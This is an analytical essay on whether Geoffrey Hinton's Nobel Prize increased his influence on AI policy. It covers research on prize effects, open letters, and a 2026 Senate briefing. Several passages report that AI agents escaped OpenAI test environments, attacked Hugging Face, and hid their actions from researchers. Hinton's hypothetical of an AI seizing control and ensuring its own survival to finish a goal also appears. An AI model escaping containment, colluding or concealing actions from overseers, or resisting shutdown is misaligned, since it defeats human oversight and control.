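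In his short speech at the Nobel banquet on 10 December, Hinton warned about the dangers of AI. He began with existing harms, including surveillance by authoritarian governments and phishing by criminals, then moved on to new viruses and weapons that choose their own targets. He said these risks needed "urgent and forceful attention" from governments and international organisations. Turning to machines more intelligent than people, he said that companies pursuing "short-term profits" would not put safety first, and that researchers urgently needed to find out how to stop such machines from wanting control. Ten months later, BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* quoted both phrases.

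The order of Hinton's speech partly addresses a common criticism of him. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2023 that many people had "way overhyped" the risk and convinced the public to neglect more immediate harms, a criticism Kanebridge News recalled when he won. Hinton spent a good part of his two-minute speech on the immediate harms. Mitchell could fairly reply that she was complaining about what the public remembers.

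### What changed for Hinton

Nobody seems to have measured how the prize affected Hinton's press coverage, invitations or access to legislators. The account of the selfies is his own, and he was already famous. When he left Google in May 2023, *The New York Times* reported it on its front page and called him "the Godfather of A.I." A year later, before he won the Nobel, he told the BBC that Downing Street had consulted him about the effect of AI on jobs.

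Headline writers still prefer the "godfather" nickname. The university used it in both headlines above, and Fortune used it in a headline in September 2026. Articles usually mention the Nobel further down, as confirmation that Hinton is a serious scientist.

A better test would compare Hinton with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him but have not won a Nobel. A researcher could count how often journalists quoted each of the three on AI policy before and after October 2024, when Hinton's Nobel was announced. If his count rose much more than theirs, the prize would be a plausible cause. The comparison would be crude, because it includes only three people and Bengio was taking on official work in the same period.

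Official posts in AI governance have not depended on winning a Nobel for AI work. Bengio, who has no Nobel, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. His fellow co-chair, Maria Ressa, won hers for journalism.

Hinton's most visible contact with legislators since the prize was a closed briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders called the meeting, and Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, was the first to report it. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists three speakers: Hinton; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher. Cotra had investigated a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, by AI agents that had broken out while OpenAI was testing them.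 Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

Sanders had talked about the "extraordinary dangers" of AI before the briefing, so he was inviting people who shared his view. Only one of the three had a Nobel Prize, and Cotra's first-hand knowledge of the attack was arguably more useful that week than the prize.

Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act. He also said senators had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which checks that medicines are safe before patients take them (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He wanted government to have independent evaluators test AI models, and said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

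A week later Sanders and his allies unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The briefing is unlikely to have produced this bill, which only restricts AI and would have taken more than a week to write because it sets up a government department. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had reported six days before the briefing that senators from both parties were close to introducing their own bill. The attack on Hugging Face probably did more than any speaker to get senators interested. Hinton may have changed how some of them think about testing, but that would only become visible if a bill adopted the medicines model.

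### More papers, more citations, more people

The best evidence on the effects of prizes concerns research topics. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each award to the topics its winner was known for, defined as those on which the winner had published at least ten papers. This gave 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines.

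A simple comparison with other topics would be misleading, because juries tend to reward subjects that are already doing well. Jin and colleagues therefore matched every prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same pace in each of the ten years before the prize. The matches had to be statistically indistinguishable on six measures:

- papers published;
- citations;
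- citations of the topic's leading scientists;
- scientists who continued to work on the topic;
- newcomers;
- star scientists from the wider discipline.

They then followed both groups for ten years after the prize and measured the gap as Δ = ln Y − ln M, where Y is the figure for the prizewinning topic and M is the average for its matches. The percentage difference is e^Δ − 1. After ten years, Δ for papers was 0.335, or 40% more papers. Prizewinning topics also had 33% more citations, 37% more newcomers and 47% more star scientists, and 55% more of their existing scientists stayed. The gaps opened in the first year after the prize. Funding didn't explain them, at least among the 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health, where grants stayed flat.

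These differences are large, but they are averages, and 40% of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches. The matching also cannot account for everything, because a jury may know from conversations and unpublished results that a subject is about to take off before any count of papers shows it. Jin and colleagues call their design non-causal for this kind of reason.

More importantly for Hinton, all six outcomes are counts of papers, citations or people, so a mistaken idea that attracted thousands of researchers would score as well as a correct one. Jin and colleagues say that empirical work, including their own, has not been able to establish whether prizes pick the best research. They found that attention moves towards whatever a jury has honoured. Some of that attention comes at other researchers' expense. *The missing Nobels* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026) cites a study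 of a prestigious American appointment for biomedical researchers, which found that related papers by scientists who had not received it lost citations after the appointment was made.

Hinton's case is also far from the average. The growth was greatest when the honoured work was recent, and it was greater when the prize belonged to a single discipline. Hinton, a computer scientist, won a physics prize for work he had done four decades earlier, on a subject that already had more researchers and money than almost any other. He wanted attention for AI safety, on which he had published so little that it would almost certainly not count as one of his topics under the ten-paper rule.

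### How much of prestige is fame

Agarwal and colleagues tried to measure the prestige of international science prizes. They screened about 2,700 and kept the 99 that met at least one of four tests, such as appearing on three or more official lists or getting at least 40 Wikipedia page views a day. They then ranked the 99 by combining five indicators using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights several measures so that their combination captures as much of the variation among them as possible.

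| Indicator | Weight in the index |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 29.8% |
| News mentions | 28.5% |
| Ratings in surveys of experts | 26.3% |
| Prize money | 13.2% |
| Age of the prize | 2.1% |

Page views and news mentions together carry 58.3% of the weight, more than twice as much as the expert ratings. Agarwal and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they define prestige as esteem and visibility both inside and outside science. The measures also overlap, since the prizes that experts rate highly tend to be the ones people look up. But fame can raise a prize's rank, and a high rank doesn't directly measure how well its juries choose. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and offer some evidence. Between 2015 and 2024, juries with a national base honoured 471 scientists working in their own country, 40% more than the 336 implied by where each field's most-cited researchers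 were located.

Turing and Nobel winners are rarely among the most-cited 1% in their fields but stand out for unusual combinations of ideas, so a good jury can notice qualities that counting citations would miss.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that computer science receives about 1.4 major recognitions a year for every thousand academics at leading American universities, roughly a quarter of the rate in physics. None of the 99 prizes is specifically for AI. Alfred Nobel's will of 1895 fixed the Nobel categories, so Hinton could win a Nobel only through physics.

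This scarcity probably makes a Nobel more valuable to an AI researcher. Experts already knew from the Turing Award that Hinton was outstanding. Senators know what a Nobel is, but most people have never heard of the Turing Award, and in 2024 Fortune described it to its readers as "basically the Nobel Prize of computer science".

Juries also name only 1.9 people per award on average, at a time when teams produce most important research. Hinton was the only one of the Boltzmann machine's three inventors to receive the Nobel. The other two, Ackley and Sejnowski, know as much about how it works as he does, but journalists do not ask them whether AI will end humanity.

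### The cost of taking sides

A laureate who campaigns may also lose credibility. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, a University of Warwick working paper, tested how people respond when scientists make their politics public. They showed each of 1,704 Americans profiles of five invented scientists, varying gender, field, seniority and university at random. Each profile included a short Twitter biography and a real tweet that signalled one of five positions, from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican. Respondents rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10 and their own willingness to read an opinion piece by someone similar. To encourage honest answers, the researchers promised to send them a piece by a real scientist who matched their preferences.

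| Scientist's apparent politics | Credibility compared with a neutral scientist | Willingness to read |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | −10.7% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | −4.5% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −42% |

On average, respondents rated politically neutral scientists the most credible, but ratings differed sharply by party. Democrats marked strongly Republican scientists down by 60%, and Republicans marked strongly Democratic ones down by 26%. A second sample of 2,000 people gave almost the same results. A sample of 135 journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible, while the 5% loss for Democratic scientists was too small to distinguish from zero.

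The experiment doesn't fit Hinton very well, because many people have already heard of him. The invented scientists had no reputation, so respondents had little besides a tweet to judge them by. None of the profiles mentioned a Nobel. A prestigious university and a full professorship raised credibility on average, which suggests that a prize might soften the penalty, although a prestigious university made strongly Republican scientists less credible.

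The biggest difference is that Alabrese and colleagues tested signals of membership in a political camp, on questions where Americans know which side they are on, while Hinton argues for a policy. In 2025 he signed a statement alongside both Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama. In an earlier experiment closer to his situation, Kotcher and colleagues found that climate scientists lost very little credibility by advocating policies, except when they advocated nuclear power.

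That could change if AI becomes a party issue. Sanders invited senators from both parties to hear Hinton, but he is one of the best-known politicians on the American left. If voters come to associate strict AI rules with one party, Hinton will come to resemble the profiles in the experiment more closely.

### Three winners of the same award

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for making deep neural networks practical. Hinton and Bengio now think AI could cause a catastrophe. A few days after Hinton won the Nobel, LeCun told *The Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Their disagreement shows that winning the Turing Award does not make someone reliable on this question.

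The two-to-one split among Hinton, Bengio and LeCun does not settle the question either, because their views are not independent. LeCun did postdoctoral research in Hinton's laboratory and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs. The jury also did not choose them to represent the views of computer scientists.

Their arguments are more useful than their awards. LeCun has long argued that language models lack a working understanding of the physical world and cannot plan properly, so today's methods will not lead to human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will be able to build in goals and limits. Hinton replies that nobody has to build in a desire for control. Ma reports Hinton's example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately clever system might decide to get rid of people, while a cleverer one would understand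 that nobody meant this. But even the cleverer one might take control away from people, because that is often the easiest way to get something done, and it would try to survive long enough to finish.

They disagree, then, about whether an AI will seek control as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. People can weigh evidence on this question without knowing who has won a prize. Hinton says that in the Hugging Face attack, the agents were told to exploit a software flaw and worked out for themselves how to collaborate and hide their actions from the researchers. This supports his view, though the agents' assigned task already amounted to hacking.

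The Nobel committee did not consider Hinton's dispute with LeCun when it awarded Hinton the prize, but a newspaper reader who sees "Nobel laureate" before only Hinton's name could easily assume that the dispute had been settled.

The title of Nobel laureate is even harder to interpret because Demis Hassabis also holds it. The day after Hinton's award, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague John Jumper won half of the chemistry prize for using AI to predict the structure of proteins. GZERO Media's *What two Nobel Prizes mean for AI* described the awards as a celebration of AI at its best, not a warning of how it can go wrong. Google could celebrate both prizes, and Hinton, a former employee, attended an informal party at its Silicon Valley headquarters on the day he won, according to Kanebridge News.

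Both laureates consider the danger real, and both signed a warning about extinction in 2023. But Hinton wants government evaluators to examine AI developers, and Hassabis runs one of them, Google DeepMind. His Nobel is evidence that he is a superb scientist, and perhaps that AI can do a great deal of good, but not that Google DeepMind's safety framework is strict enough. He has an obvious stake in that question.

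The prize is also probably not why governments listen to Hassabis. Burnham sought the views of Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman for his Manchester Compact. All three run companies that build frontier models, but only Hassabis has a Nobel.

### Signatures on open letters

Campaigners collect laureates' signatures for open letters about AI, and editors put the laureates in the headlines. The prize seems to draw attention to these letters too, but it is harder to establish what governments and companies did next.

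The two best-known AI letters of 2023 came before Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize. In March the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hopfield signed the letter, but Hinton did not. No laboratory announced a pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed it, but LeCun did not.

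Eight days later Rishi Sunak announced the summit that took place at Bletchley Park. He had already met the heads of the three leading laboratories on 24 May, so the statement can't be the whole explanation, but no later letter has been followed so quickly by nearly as much government action. None of the signatories had a Nobel for AI at the time, but their warning was new, and it came partly from the heads of the companies, who were saying that their own product might be catastrophic.

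In April 2025 Hinton and the Nobel-winning economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart signed a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from removing itself from the control of its non-profit parent. OpenAI announced within two weeks that the non-profit would stay in control. The attorneys general were already looking into the plan and several other groups had objected, so the laureates may have added little. But unlike most letters about AI, theirs went to officials with the legal power to block a specific transaction.

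Since then the requests have been much broader.

| Letter | Nobel winners | Main request | What has followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines, September 2025 | 10 | International limits on AI, in force by the end of 2026 | No agreement |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | 5 | A ban until it is safe and the public wants it | A US Senate bill for a permanent ban |
| "We Must Act Now", July 2026 | 16 | Preparation for AI's effect on the economy | No policy publicly linked to it |
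| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Winners in at least four fields | A treaty on AI in nuclear command, and a means to halt AI that improves itself | No treaty |
| International regulator, October 2026 | Hinton, among 400 scientists | An international regulator, and publication of security breaches | No regulator |

The red lines letter had the most impressive list of signatories and the clearest deadline. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, more than 200 people signed, including an OpenAI co-founder and a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, though not the chief executives. They wanted limits that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but did not say what those limits should be. Transformer predicted that American opposition would prevent much from happening. The deadline is now less than four weeks away, and the UN's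 talks on "common understandings" do not begin until May 2027.

Fortune (2025) noted that the superintelligence statement drew an unusually wide range of signatories, from AI scientists to celebrities and faith leaders. SiliconANGLE (2025) found that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed too. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, counts five Nobel laureates, of whom only Hinton won for work related to building AI. The others are Frank Wilczek, who won for work on quarks; John Mather, who won for work on the early universe; the economist Daron Acemoğlu; and Beatrice Fihn. The 2017 peace prize went to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which Fihn ran, rather than to Fihn herself.

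The other four may be as well informed as any thoughtful person, and Acemoğlu has studied how AI affects jobs. Their signatures are good evidence that the worry extends beyond AI laboratories, but a legislator can learn little from them about how likely the danger is.

The campaigners also overstated their case. They published a poll in which 5% of Americans supported the current unregulated development of AI, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark turned this into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", though somebody who wants more regulation may still want America to develop it first. The statement would lift the ban once there was a "broad scientific consensus" on safety, but it did not specify who would decide when that existed. The disagreement among the three Turing winners shows how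 hard that would be to decide.

Sanders's bill is the closest thing to a result of the statement, but it came eleven months later, and its ban is permanent, unlike the statement's. By then, the escapes from OpenAI's test environments had given senators a better reason to act than the statement's list of signatories.

Two of the efforts came within days of each other in July 2026. More than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives, including 16 laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", which warned that AI could transform the economy within a decade (SantaBanta's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026)). Many of the laureates are probably economists, which would make this the letter whose subject best matches its laureates' expertise.

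Meanwhile, another group of laureates met at the Vatican from 14 to 16 July. The meeting had more than 200 participants, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their text, which appears in The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), became known as the Rome Declaration. The astronomer Brian Schmidt, who won the physics prize in 2011, said that bringing the groups together had clarified the risk. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, thought the declaration's practical value would depend on whether governments turned it into rules (Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

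Two weeks later more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders published their own appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, about the danger of AI that automates AI research. Clarke calls its request to the US government vague. But the signatories can slow the work down themselves, unlike laureates outside a laboratory. By late September OpenAI and SpaceX had backed Anthropic's calls for a slower pace, according to Ma, and Hinton called this better than nothing but not good enough.

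World leaders called for pacing and coordination at the UN General Assembly that month, a year after the red lines letter. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted practical solutions. In October, Hinton and Bengio again signed a call, with about 400 other scientists, for an international regulator and a duty to make AI breaches public (Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The duty to publish breaches is more achievable, because a single country could impose it. An international regulator would need the support of the United States, which voted against even the UN's scientific panel.
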